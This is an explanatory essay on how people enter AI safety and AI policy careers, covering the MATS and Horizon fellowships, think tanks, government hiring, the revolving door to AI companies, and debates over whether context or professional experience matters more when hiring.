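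In a second alumni survey, in 2025, MATS asked how the programme had helped and received 123 responses. Increased research or technical skill was the most common answer, named by 32 people, but 30 named a stronger CV, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. MATS's written summary ranks skill behind connections and CVs, which contradicts its own figures.

Replying to the survey was voluntary, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to do so. People are also poor judges of why they were hired. An alumnus may credit new skills for a job offer when the employer mainly noticed the name MATS, or the reverse. Still, even satisfied alumni mention their CVs almost as often as their skills, which would make sense if a place at MATS now works as a credential.

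The earlier survey's results were broadly similar. When MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them in job applications, 49% said it had increased their skills and 38% said it had given them "legible career capital", meaning achievements an employer can easily recognise. The gap between the skills and CV answers was smaller in 2025, but the samples are too small and the questions too different to call this a trend.

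Some employers now ask about fellowships. The AI Security Institute's advert for research scientists lists training through MATS or a similar programme as a useful signal and doesn't mention degrees. A company that runs its own fellowship, as Anthropic does, has less need of such signals when hiring its fellows because it has already seen their work.

If fellowships such as MATS mostly make people better researchers, doubling the number of places should produce more good research. If they mostly identify people who were already good, doubling the number of places would make a fellowship a less impressive credential, and ambitious applicants would soon need something else as well.

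About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 MATS programme, which used a language model to screen and grade them before mentors chose roughly 120. For applicants who wanted to run experiments, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the technical mark was for machine learning engineering, with the rest split between software engineering and maths. Applicants received no separate marks for a degree, though a doctorate presumably helped their research score.

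MATS then adjusted the research score for relevance. It kept the full score if an applicant's experience was directly related to the projects they had applied for, multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was in an adjacent area, and by 0.6 if it was distant. A physicist whose research scored 90 out of 100 but was distant from the projects would end up with 54, while a student with a small, directly related project on language models would keep a score of 60.

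This is because a mentor with twelve weeks can't spend eight of them teaching the basics. But it is somewhat at odds with the call for the next round, in which MATS welcomes technical researchers with no machine learning experience. These researchers can get in without a PhD, but it would help to complete a relevant project first, and people usually do that in another fellowship.

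## How did people from these communities come to work in AI policy?

Governments could not offer researchers the high salaries or access to the best models that AI companies could. Few specialists applied, which left room for outsiders. In its review *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the charity evaluator Founders Pledge reports that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government, which it attributes to low pay and a slow hiring process that applicants struggle to navigate. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI.

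As late as October 2026, no member of the House of Representatives seems to have employed anyone to work solely on AI. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first person to do so. Moran says that in other offices, the staffer who handles AI also covers several other subjects. Congressional committees have more technical knowledge, which they share with members in briefings. But the party in power hires most of their experts, so a committee can lose many of them after an election.

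An office, such as a senator's, that can't afford an AI specialist can accept a fellow, who works there full-time while someone else pays the salary. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, attributes the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay people who work in the federal government. Paying fellows is a legal way for donors who think Washington is neglecting AI, as Open Philanthropy did, to put knowledgeable people near the officials who make decisions.

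### How the Horizon fellowship works

Remco Zwetsloot, a co-founder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, first encountered the shortage in 2019, while helping to recruit staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University. By then he had studied for a PhD in political science and worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. Many people who interested him knew a great deal about AI but had never worked in policy. In a 2023 interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, he calls hiring them "really risky". It was often easier to hire someone from policy and teach them the basics of AI.

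Even CSET, a think tank that depended on effective altruist money from its main funder, Open Philanthropy, often preferred policy experience to knowledge of AI. Zwetsloot thought this wasted good technical people, but he knew of few programmes that could train them. Open Philanthropy agreed to try one and provided almost $3 million for a first class of fellows in 2022. It also housed the project, because Zwetsloot had never run a non-profit and had no legal organisation to receive the money. The project, Horizon, then became independent, and he now runs it with Joan Gass, according to fundsforNGOs, a website about grants.

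Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's call for its 2027 class. Applicants answer written questions by the end of August 2026, and Horizon then interviews them, checks their references and sets a short paid work test. It plans to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants don't need policy experience, but competitive ones can show that they know their technology from a job, a course, research or "deep self-study". Horizon says it values attitude, abilities and knowledge more than formal credentials.

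Credentials affect which grade of the Horizon fellowship an applicant enters. A full fellow typically has either a PhD or at least three years' relevant work experience. Junior fellows have neither, and Horizon places them only in think tanks, so under the current rules a new graduate can't use the fellowship to go straight into a senator's office. Horizon has also added a senior grade for people who typically have at least twelve years' work experience, much of it in leadership.

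From January to March the fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. They mostly learn how the federal government works, which an engineer would otherwise pick up slowly and by making mistakes on the job. They also practise writing memos, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people who work on technology policy.

In April and May the fellows look for hosts. They choose which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions, comments on applications and helps them prepare for interviews. Hosts can turn them down, but most fellows get several offers, and Horizon reports that nearly 100% find a place.

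Full-time work usually starts in the summer. It lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for the others, who may be able to stay for a second term. Horizon pays junior fellows a base salary of $78,000, full fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, and gives each fellow $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. The host chooses and supervises the work.

By 2026 Horizon counted more than 100 fellows and alumni. It says over 90% of the alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government. Founders Pledge, writing when Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, gave the figure as 100%. Either rate would be impressive, but like the placement rate at MATS, neither shows what the fellows would have done without the fellowship. Zwetsloot says he looks for people willing to live on a public salary in the long run, and some of them would surely have found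 policy jobs in Washington on their own.

All the fellows Founders Pledge interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. They may have overstated its effect, because Horizon had given them a career and Founders Pledge was deciding whether to recommend it to donors. Still, without it, a software engineer who had never worked in policy would probably have stayed in software. Horizon may therefore have changed more careers than MATS, whose applicants mostly want to work on AI safety already.

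In July 2026 Horizon advertised a second programme, for people who need less training. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) reproduces the call for people who can be useful in an executive branch office "from day one". Established professionals typically need two to six years' relevant experience and earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows typically need ten to fifteen years or more and earn at least $250,000. Horizon encourages former government employees to apply and prefers people who hold or have held a security clearance.

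The Rapid Response programme reverses some of Horizon's original reasoning. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. Few government jobs pay $250,000. Horizon seems to have decided that agencies need experienced people quickly, even if some of them leave.

### Where Horizon's money comes from

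Open Philanthropy got much of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so the gift would have covered more than four years at that rate.

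Horizon's other supporters include the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon had to raise money from a wide range of sources to survive, but outsiders can't easily check how widely it has done so. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists 2024 grants of $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor hands over money, takes the tax deduction and later recommends where the money should go. The filings name the fund manager but not the donor, so the $10.9 million could have come from many new supporters or a single existing one.

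Horizon says it takes no money from governments or companies. That policy would still allow a gift from someone who became rich by working at OpenAI.

### The charge of buying influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help him write AI legislation, and all three had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, did too, and his fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI. Other fellows were at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and on two of the committees working on AI rules.

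The critics cited by Politico thought the fellows belonged to a network that wanted Washington to focus on the long-term dangers of AI. They feared that Congress would neglect rules on the harms AI companies were already causing. They also pointed to the network's ties to those companies, and Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, later attacked the same donors for nearly the opposite reason. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. He was still making the argument in September 2026, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. He says groups linked to effective altruism want tougher regulation that would hold America back.

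The critics of 2023 thought the donors were distracting Congress from regulating AI companies, while Sacks thinks they want to regulate the companies too much. Both could be partly right if the donors wanted strict rules for the most advanced models and cared less about the AI already in use. But such rules would hardly have favoured OpenAI and Anthropic, which build those models.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest, and he described the AI industry as "inserting its staffers into Congress". His objection applies even if no fellow has done anything wrong. Similarly, a judge who owns shares in a company shouldn't hear its case, even if she would rule fairly, because nobody else could be sure that she had.

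Stretton's principle is sound, but "the AI industry" is a poor description of Horizon's known backers. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant when OpenAI was still a non-profit, and it has spent far more on making AI safe than a company hoping for weak rules would want. Its interest in AI policy comes mostly from conviction. Conflict-of-interest rules usually concern money because money is easier to trace than conviction. But a voter who disagrees with Open Philanthropy about AI might not care whether the person advising her senator is there because of a donor's profits or beliefs.

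Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology, and leaves the direction of a fellow's work entirely to the host. Zwetsloot adds that he ran the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want a specific policy outcome. He also says that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

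According to the Washington Examiner, Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has taken fellows too. Some fellows have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI or warn against overregulating it. If Horizon enforced a party line, it would have stopped these fellows from publishing or never chosen them.

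Horizon could still end up with like-minded fellows even if it doesn't screen applicants for their views. Effective altruists hear about the fellowship from friends and on their own forums, and many have already spent years reading about AI, which helps in a selection process that rewards self-study. If 40% of applicants were worried about an AI catastrophe and selectors looked only at knowledge of AI, perhaps 60% of the fellows would be worried. These percentages are invented because Horizon doesn't publish its fellows' views. An anonymous survey of applicants and fellows would be a fairly cheap way to get the real ones.

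### Has anyone shown that the fellows changed policy?

To show influence, someone would have to find a decision that would have gone differently without the fellow. Drafts of a bill might show this if an important clause first appeared in the fellow's version and matched what a donor wanted. Messages from a donor telling a fellow what to write would be stronger evidence. A researcher could also compare offices that hosted a fellow with offices that wanted one but didn't get one. There must be quite a few of these, since most fellows turn down at least one offer. If the two groups had sponsored similar AI bills before the fellows arrived and different ones afterwards, the fellows would be a plausible cause.

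Nobody seems to have published anything like this. The closest attempt is the Washington Examiner's account of Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office and Elizabeth Warren's wrote joint letters raising concerns about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Many effective altruists support restrictions on selling such chips to China. Banks's office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act.

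The fellow may have influenced Banks, or Banks may have asked for a fellow because he was already worried about China. The timing fits both explanations equally well. National security hawks support chip controls for their own reasons, and a senator who wants to write a bill about chips would naturally want help from someone who understands them.

The Washington Examiner also found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention export controls. One supported them while working for the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, so it is unsurprising that a fellow there worked on the subject.

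Fellows may have more influence over what an office pays attention to than over the text of a bill. Suppose a senator asks a fellow for a memo on the five AI problems that Congress should deal with first. The fellow writes it honestly, and the senator is free to ignore it. But if nobody else in the office knows enough about AI to suggest a sixth problem, the fellow has already decided much of what the senator will consider. Few congressional staff specialise in AI, so this could happen often, and it would leave no evidence for a journalist to find.

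Horizon raises money on the promise that its fellows will make a difference, but it says that they supply knowledge while their hosts set the goals. That distinction is reasonable for questions such as how many chips a data centre needs. It works less well for questions such as which dangers are most urgent, because the answers depend on both knowledge and values.

Others are spending much more to influence AI policy. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, counts over $180 million that AI companies, their executives and their investors gave to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, about fifteen times Good Ventures' $11.8 million gift to Horizon in 2023. Dollar totals don't show which spending has more effect, though. A full fellow costs about $150,000 a year in salary and stipends at current rates, so the Horizon gift would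 pay for almost 80 years of full-time work inside government. A campaign donor can spend the same amount on television adverts and have no contact with the people who draft bills.

### Older fellowships in Congress

Privately funded fellowships existed before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a programme for scientists in Congress since 1973, and individual scientific societies pay for many of the places. The much newer TechCongress does something similar for people who work in technology. Stretton's principle would also count against some of these fellowships, because a society of physicists, for example, has an interest in how much Congress spends on physics.

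The AAAS programme normally requires a doctorate, or a master's degree for engineers with work experience. An office that takes one of its fellows knows that a university has assessed the fellow's expertise, whereas Horizon's selectors may be the first to assess a self-taught applicant. But a doctorate in chemistry isn't evidence that its holder will be impartial about chemical regulation, so stricter credential requirements wouldn't have addressed Politico's complaint.

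The number of sponsors makes a bigger difference. When many societies each pay for one or two fellows, their interests vary, and an office can choose among them. The Horizon fellowship started with a single funder that had strong views on AI. The older programmes are no longer fully separate from Horizon, because it now makes grants too. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress's foundation and $150,000 to AAAS.

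Congress could avoid the problem by hiring specialists itself, as Moran is doing. Irwin expects other members to follow. Zwetsloot agrees that government needs its own permanent expertise and says fellowships are too small to be a long-term solution.

### Think tanks

A think tank can hire people whom a government office wouldn't consider yet, and give them a reason to meet officials. CSET did this for Zwetsloot and for Horizon's senior director of programmes, who both worked there before Horizon existed. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, went on to run RAND, a much larger research organisation that has advised the American government since the 1940s. The Washington Examiner cites a description of Matheny as a "luminary" among effective altruists. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board for a time, and RAND has hosted Horizon fellows.

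Moving between these organisations is therefore fairly easy for someone who already works at one of them. A person might do a Horizon placement at RAND, spend the second year in a federal agency and then apply for a permanent job there with references from both. Formal qualifications in AI policy hardly exist, so these employers could judge the person by their memos instead.

There is better evidence that RAND influenced policy than that any fellow did. At an internal meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that RAND's analysis had "informed new export controls" and an executive action he expected from the White House the following week. The head of a research organisation has reason to exaggerate its influence, and "informed" could mean that an official read a report and then did what he had already planned. Still, Matheny claimed a part in specific decisions, while Horizon's critics have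 only been able to point to suspicious timing.

GovAI, founded at Yale in 2016, was one of the first think tanks devoted to AI policy. It worked on American policy for years, sending comments to federal agencies and publishing early research on how governments could regulate AI by controlling computing power. But it had no permanent staff in Washington until about a year ago. In November 2026, GovAI (2026) announced that it had opened a permanent office there. Its American policy research team has five people, and GovAI hopes to expand it to dozens in the coming years.

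GovAI already trains more people in Washington than it employs there to do research. It took 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026, each for three months of full-time work. According to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, fellows choose their own research project and an expert guides them. The fellowship is open to people at the start of their careers and to experienced professionals from related fields.

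Its other new programme teaches AI policy part-time to people who keep their jobs in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Three classes have finished, and a fourth will finish in December 2026. When CSET was hiring in 2019, it found it easier to teach AI to people who knew about government than to teach government to people who knew about AI, as Horizon does. The programme also raises fewer questions about who pays the staff, because officials still receive their salaries from the public, though a donor could influence what they learn.

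GovAI's recent research covers more than human extinction. In the past year, its researchers have published on American jobs, the cost of building data centres, the armed forces' slow adoption of AI, and whether AI could help someone attack the power grid. This range may partly reflect what people in Washington want to read. It also means a labour economist or a power engineer could be useful at GovAI without having followed ten years of argument on LessWrong.

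### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government hired AI specialists directly. In 2023 it set up a small taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its early senior staff included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at GovAI and OpenAI. Both had doctorates, but they came from outside the civil service, where senior officials have often spent their whole careers.

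The institute needed people who could test the most advanced models, and in 2023 nearly all of them worked at AI companies or a handful of research groups. A civil servant who had regulated medicines for twenty years would have known how to run an inspection, but not how to uncover a language model's hidden dangerous abilities. The institute still recruits from much the same places, and from MATS.

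Direct employment removes the conflict that Stretton complains about in Washington, since no donor pays the researcher's salary, but it doesn't remove the dependence on a small community. Donors linked to effective altruism have helped to fund MATS, so in some cases they will have paid for the training that got a person the job. This is less worrying than paying someone already in the job, because a civil servant who has finished a fellowship no longer needs anything from its funders unless she hopes to go back to them later.

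### From government to AI companies

People also leave government for AI companies, which want staff who know how officials think. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Dean Ball, a former senior adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and a main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was to start on 6 July as head of a new team called Strategic Futures. The team would study the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and the relationship between AI companies, governments and society.

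Dina describes Ball as a policy operator rather than a researcher. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, evidently thought experience writing the government's AI policy was worth paying for. In the same month, it also recruited Noam Shazeer, one of Google's leading AI scientists.

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, objects to such moves. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that AI companies hire former officials to help them get benefits such as weak regulation and valuable contracts. Sacks has also complained about former Democratic staff, but for a different reason. Digital Journal reports that he accused Anthropic of keeping Democratic-aligned staffers to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", which involved more regulation than Trump's.

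A former official may explain to a company how an agency works, which is legal and sometimes useful to both. She may also ask an old colleague for a favour. Job titles don't show which happens more often. Meeting records would help, as would comparing the contracts that companies won before and after they hired someone from the agency.

Officials may also start to favour a company before they leave government. Someone drafting rules for AI developers might go easy on a company that could offer her a job next year, even if they never discuss it. There is no evidence that Ball did this, and he could have written the same plan with no thought of working for OpenAI. This risk is harder to manage than the one Horizon creates because an official's next employer, unlike a fellow's funder, isn't known from the first day. A government could make officials wait a year or two before joining a company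 affected by their work, but AI specialists are already reluctant to take public jobs, and the wait would give some of them another reason to refuse.

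## What is context, and can it outweigh experience?

OpenAI evidently valued what Dean Ball had learned in government, but small AI safety organisations are often less receptive to experienced applicants. Gergő (2025), in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles*, describes a pattern he noticed among dozens of people he had talked to at effective altruism conferences. They take an introductory AI safety course, decide to change careers and apply for very competitive jobs, including some at Open Philanthropy. Employers reject them early without explanation, sometimes for jobs below the level they have already reached.

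Gergő, who blogs about building up the AI safety field, thinks many of these people have the skills but lack context. One highly skilled professional applied to be Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, was rejected in the first round and couldn't understand why. Shortly afterwards, the applicant went to an effective altruism conference and told Gergő, "Oh, I get it now."

His long list of things worth knowing starts with what each organisation does and how it expects to reduce the risk. It includes books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and terms such as "p(doom)", someone's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. It also covers the collapse of FTX and why people in AI safety are trying to distance themselves from effective altruism.

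Some of this context would help anyone do the job. A programme manager who doesn't know that two other charities have already tried an idea may spend a year repeating it. Other items do more to show that a candidate is an insider than to help with the work. One reader objected that no jobseeker needed to look up a certain name on the list, and Gergő agreed to remove it. He says much of the list matters mainly in organisations with roots in the effective altruist and rationalist communities, and expects parts of it to matter less as the field grows.

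### Skill and context

Gergő draws a chart with skill on one axis and context on the other. He thinks people with more of both are more likely to get hired and to do a lot of good, but that someone with less can still have a huge influence by being in the right place at the right time. He also thinks experimental research on models, information security, communications and operations need less context than broad policy strategy, theoretical research, management and fundraising from donors inside the community.

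Ruth, the aviation regulator who applied to a London charity, might score 9 out of 10 for skill and 2 for context. Her 26-year-old rival might score 3 and 8. A third applicant, Daniel, has spent six years in a transport ministry and two at an AI safety think tank, and might score 7 for each. Daniel has the highest total, and most employers would take him if they could find him. Ruth and her rival tie on 11, so the charity can't use the totals to choose between them. The charity would do better to ask which low score could rise sooner. Ruth might raise her context score to 6 by the spring, but her rival can't gain sixteen years' experience of regulating airlines in a few months.

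Gergő nonetheless expects managers to prefer the less experienced insider for senior jobs that need a lot of context and agreement, because an experienced professional might argue with them about which dangers from AI matter most. The professional may well be older than the manager, and Gergő expects managers to assume that older people are harder to persuade, which he thinks is probably true on average. He expects context to matter less for junior jobs, because an organisation can more easily steer a young recruit.

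In most professions, employers ask for more experience as jobs become more senior. Gergő predicts that in AI safety they will sometimes accept less. This is his impression from talking to people, and he offers no hiring records to support it.

### Jobs that nobody advertises

Gergő also wouldn't be surprised if organisations filled 30 to 50% of paid roles without open recruitment. A manager may ask a few contacts for names, or start paying someone who has been volunteering. Another may meet someone at a conference, offer them a small contract and keep them on if the work is good.

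Conor Barnes, who manages 80,000 Hours' job board, replied that it depends heavily on seniority. He estimated that more than 80% of senior hires happen without a public advert, compared with about 20% of junior ones. The two men's guesses fit together if between a sixth and a half of all hires are senior, which would put the overall share without an advert between 30% and 50%. These are still guesses, because although Barnes sees more adverts than almost anyone, nobody sends him the jobs that were never advertised.

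If Barnes is roughly right, experienced outsiders lose most from this habit, because they never hear about the posts that suit them. The habit also makes adverts a poor guide to how organisations choose their leaders. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* looks at three years of adverts from 80,000 Hours' board. For leadership posts, employers most often wanted management skills together with operations, strategy or policy skills, and research skills weren't very important. So employers who advertise for a leader do seem to want the skills people usually get from domain experience, though those who ask a friend instead may want something else.

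Organisations have practical reasons not to advertise jobs. An open hiring round can involve several interviews, paid work tests and a trial of up to a week, and one organisation said in 2026 that it had received 670 applications for a single post.

### What employers say they want

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up the results. The employers' best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. They found this much more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications.

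The reason was a shortage of people who could supervise. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors properly, so a bad hire takes up mentoring time that the organisation can't easily replace. References from strangers don't solve the problem because, as the write-up puts it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A reference is more useful from someone whose standards the employer knows. If a mentor has supervised twenty fellows and called only two of them excellent, the employer learns something when she praises a third. MATS Research suggests giving every fellow a structured mentor assessment of qualities such as research judgement, speed and independence.

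Teichman calls the results a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, so they don't show how many of the 23 ranked a recommendation first. Most of the interviews concerned technical work. MATS also has an interest in the finding because its programme supplies this kind of recommendation. Still, employers have little reason to lie about what persuades them, and Altair's remark about having to vet strangers is consistent with the finding. Other fields have better data on whether good references predict good work, which is a separate question.

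Context and recommendations are different things, but they tend to go together. Ruth's former boss could describe sixteen years of her work in detail, but the charity wouldn't know how strict a judge he was. Her rival could offer a recommendation from a mentor the charity's director knows personally.

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) is more encouraging for outsiders. It covers 38 people running organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. For jobs other than technical research, several thought that applicants who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience could get enough context from a fellowship or from a course at BlueDot, which teaches newcomers about AI safety. For policy jobs, 80,000 Hours concluded that general policy experience was important but that one to three years was plenty. It defined this experience broadly, including reading a lot and contributing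 to public consultations.

The survey summary doesn't say how many leaders held each opinion. 80,000 Hours also wrote it for a newsletter that encouraged readers to apply for jobs, so it may understate bad news. But the leaders said people with policy experience were among the hardest to find. If employers want only one to three years of that experience and still can't find it, they probably want people who also know about AI safety.

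BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a smaller set of conversations with hiring managers in research, policy and communications. They wanted people who could lead work without much help and who cared deeply about AI risk. They didn't require years in AI safety from applicants who had done excellent work on something similar elsewhere. BlueDot calls context the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and recommends its own free 30-hour course as a first step.

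Kairos and Constellation, which train people for non-research jobs in AI safety, expect candidates for those jobs to have more context than a BlueDot course provides. In April 2026 they wrote that adverts for research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while adverts for other jobs attract hundreds of applicants, of whom often no more than five have the necessary mission alignment, context and general competence. They based this on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders over six months.

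We can't tell from that figure which of the three qualities is scarce. If 300 people apply, one in five has each quality, and the qualities are independent, then only two or three applicants will have all three. The employer could double that number by finding more people who have context, more who are competent, or more who care about the mission.

Leaders who disagree about whether a course is enough may be hiring for different jobs. Kairos and Constellation distinguish "hard" operations, such as finance and law, from "soft" operations, such as running a fellowship. They would usually hire an experienced accountant who knew nothing about AI safety, but they want someone running a fellowship to understand the field well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss.

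Many rejections may have little to do with context. In a February 2026 discussion, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Barnes defended employers by saying that applicants with great credentials often lack the context or particular skills for the job, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff. The person who started the discussion replied that any employer with 300 good applicants would choose the one who needed the least supervision. Context may therefore work as a tie-breaker. An applicant who spent a year acquiring it would improve her own chances, but unless the organisation created another job, someone else would be rejected instead.

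### Weeks, months or years

A reader who does "soft" operations at a think tank told Kairos and Constellation that they were overrating familiarity with AI safety. Her think tank covers dozens of subjects, and she thinks a really good manager can get up to speed on a new one in two or three weeks, but that managing people and projects is much harder to teach.

One of the co-authors, speaking for himself, disagreed. He wrote that a programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, and that people without a good understanding of AI safety tend to get them wrong. In his experience, it can take months to acquire enough context, and some people never do. He accepted that larger organisations could use specialists with less context. But the post he was defending also argued that motivated junior people could pick up the necessary skills fairly quickly. If they can,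 it is unclear why an experienced manager would be slower to learn the context.

Interviews with people who run AI safety organisations, published in 2026, mostly support the quicker estimate. Several interviewees said that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most non-research jobs in weeks, while professional judgement and outside relationships take years to build. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. That person learned the essentials in weeks and soon made a big difference. The interviewees disagreed about whether context or seniority should come first for research managers.

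The interviewers had only seven conversations and one written reply, mostly from organisations that work on policy or field-building. They were career changers themselves and warned that this made them more likely to see a problem. A former head of an AI safety group in Australia and New Zealand was unconvinced by the estimate of weeks. He suspected that people who gave it had low standards, and doubted that anyone would provide the individual teaching needed. He wrote that people in the field see the world in very different ways, and that anyone who reduces their views to a few bullet points hasn't understood them.

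These estimates probably refer to different amounts of knowledge. Ruth could learn the main organisations and arguments in three weeks of evenings, but she would need longer to learn enough to decide which of two research groups deserves a grant. Tom Rowlands, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was giving his own opinion, made this point in reply to Gergő. He said a venture capitalist might have excellent skills for grantmaking but would still have to learn the strengths and weaknesses of different plans for reducing AI risk, and who was already funding what.

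The learning time matters less the longer the person stays. Suppose Ruth would do 30% more useful work than her rival once she knew the field, and none before then. If learning took one month, she would overtake him after a little over four months in the job. If it took six, she would need 26 months. But if there were a one in three chance that she never learned the field and stayed on achieving nothing, the charity should expect less work from her than from her rival however long she stayed.

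The worry that some people never acquire context is more serious than the worry that it takes months. The example is unfair to Ruth, because on her first day she would already know which officials to call, and her rival would have plenty to learn too. The charity could limit its risk by agreeing a trial period, after which either side could end the arrangement.

Experience may be getting more valuable in technical jobs. Employers told MATS Research that senior engineers use AI coding agents much better than junior ones, because they notice badly designed code that junior engineers often accept. Following the debate on LessWrong, even for years, doesn't teach this skill. The employers also expected to need fewer junior staff for routine technical work within two to five years.

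### What career changers say

In *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours, Renn describes leaving a career of more than ten years in crisis communications, much of it at the United Nations and the Red Cross. She searched for five or six months before joining SaferAI, where she explains research to policymakers and the press. An 80,000 Hours adviser introduced her to people across the field, including SaferAI's chief of staff, who encouraged her to apply for a job she hadn't seen advertised. She got the job within weeks. Those conversations taught her about the field and gave her a contact at the employer, so it's hard to say whether the knowledge or the contact got her the job.

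Cameron had been a product manager in finance for ten years. They decided to change careers in August 2023, made about twenty applications and started as a research manager at MATS in January 2025. The move took that long partly because they refused to leave London or take temporary work. While doing a BlueDot project, Cameron realised that their technical skills were very rusty and decided to look for management jobs instead. Managing people and projects turned out to be the useful part of their old career, and they now manage research at the UK AI Security Institute.

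Nathan, who had managed $20 billion of investment funds, became head of finance at Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of AI models. He applied through a general form on its website. He thinks AI safety organisations often struggle more with running the business than with the science, because so many people in the field come from research.

80,000 Hours chose these three because they had succeeded and it wanted to encourage others. All three had talked to people in the field before they were hired, and Cameron and Nathan had also read a good deal about AI risk. None of them describes the ideas as especially hard to learn. In another success story, *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*, someone who had been a school principal in Abu Dhabi for ten years describes finding a full-time AI safety role in about a year.

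In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes volunteering for two AI safety organisations, redesigning an events page for one and rebuilding the other's website. Career advisers told her that the field needed her skills, but after six months she had promising leads and no paid contract. People kept advising her to write in public to show that she shared the field's concerns, which she thought was a poor use of most people's time.

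Ben West, a hiring manager, agreed with her about the writing. He would tell applicants to show that they had succeeded at the work they wanted to be hired for. For a web designer, that presumably means a good website, which Marais had already built.

A second round of the 2026 interviews included 18 experienced professionals who had tried to enter the field, with an average of 15 years of work experience. Nine said they didn't know what employers were looking for. One had described his career differently to different organisations because he couldn't tell whether each cared more about competence or mission alignment. Most of the 18 had come forward after reading about the first round, and people who had found jobs easily would have had less reason to do so.

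### Insiders who don't know government

Many people who know AI safety well lack context about government. Employers told MATS Research that this was the main gap in candidates for policy jobs. Technically strong applicants often didn't know which agencies existed, how Congress's work differed from the executive branch's, or what a regulator could legally do. Relatively few of MATS's 23 interviews were about policy, but CSET had encountered the same problem in 2019.

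A researcher might think AI companies should have to report dangerous incidents within 72 hours. Congress could pass a law requiring it, an agency might be able to require it under its existing powers, or the government could make it a condition of federal contracts. Different people could block each route. The researcher could learn all this from a textbook, but not that the committee's senior lawyer distrusts the agency, or that one senator will support the rule only if a company from her own state asks for it.

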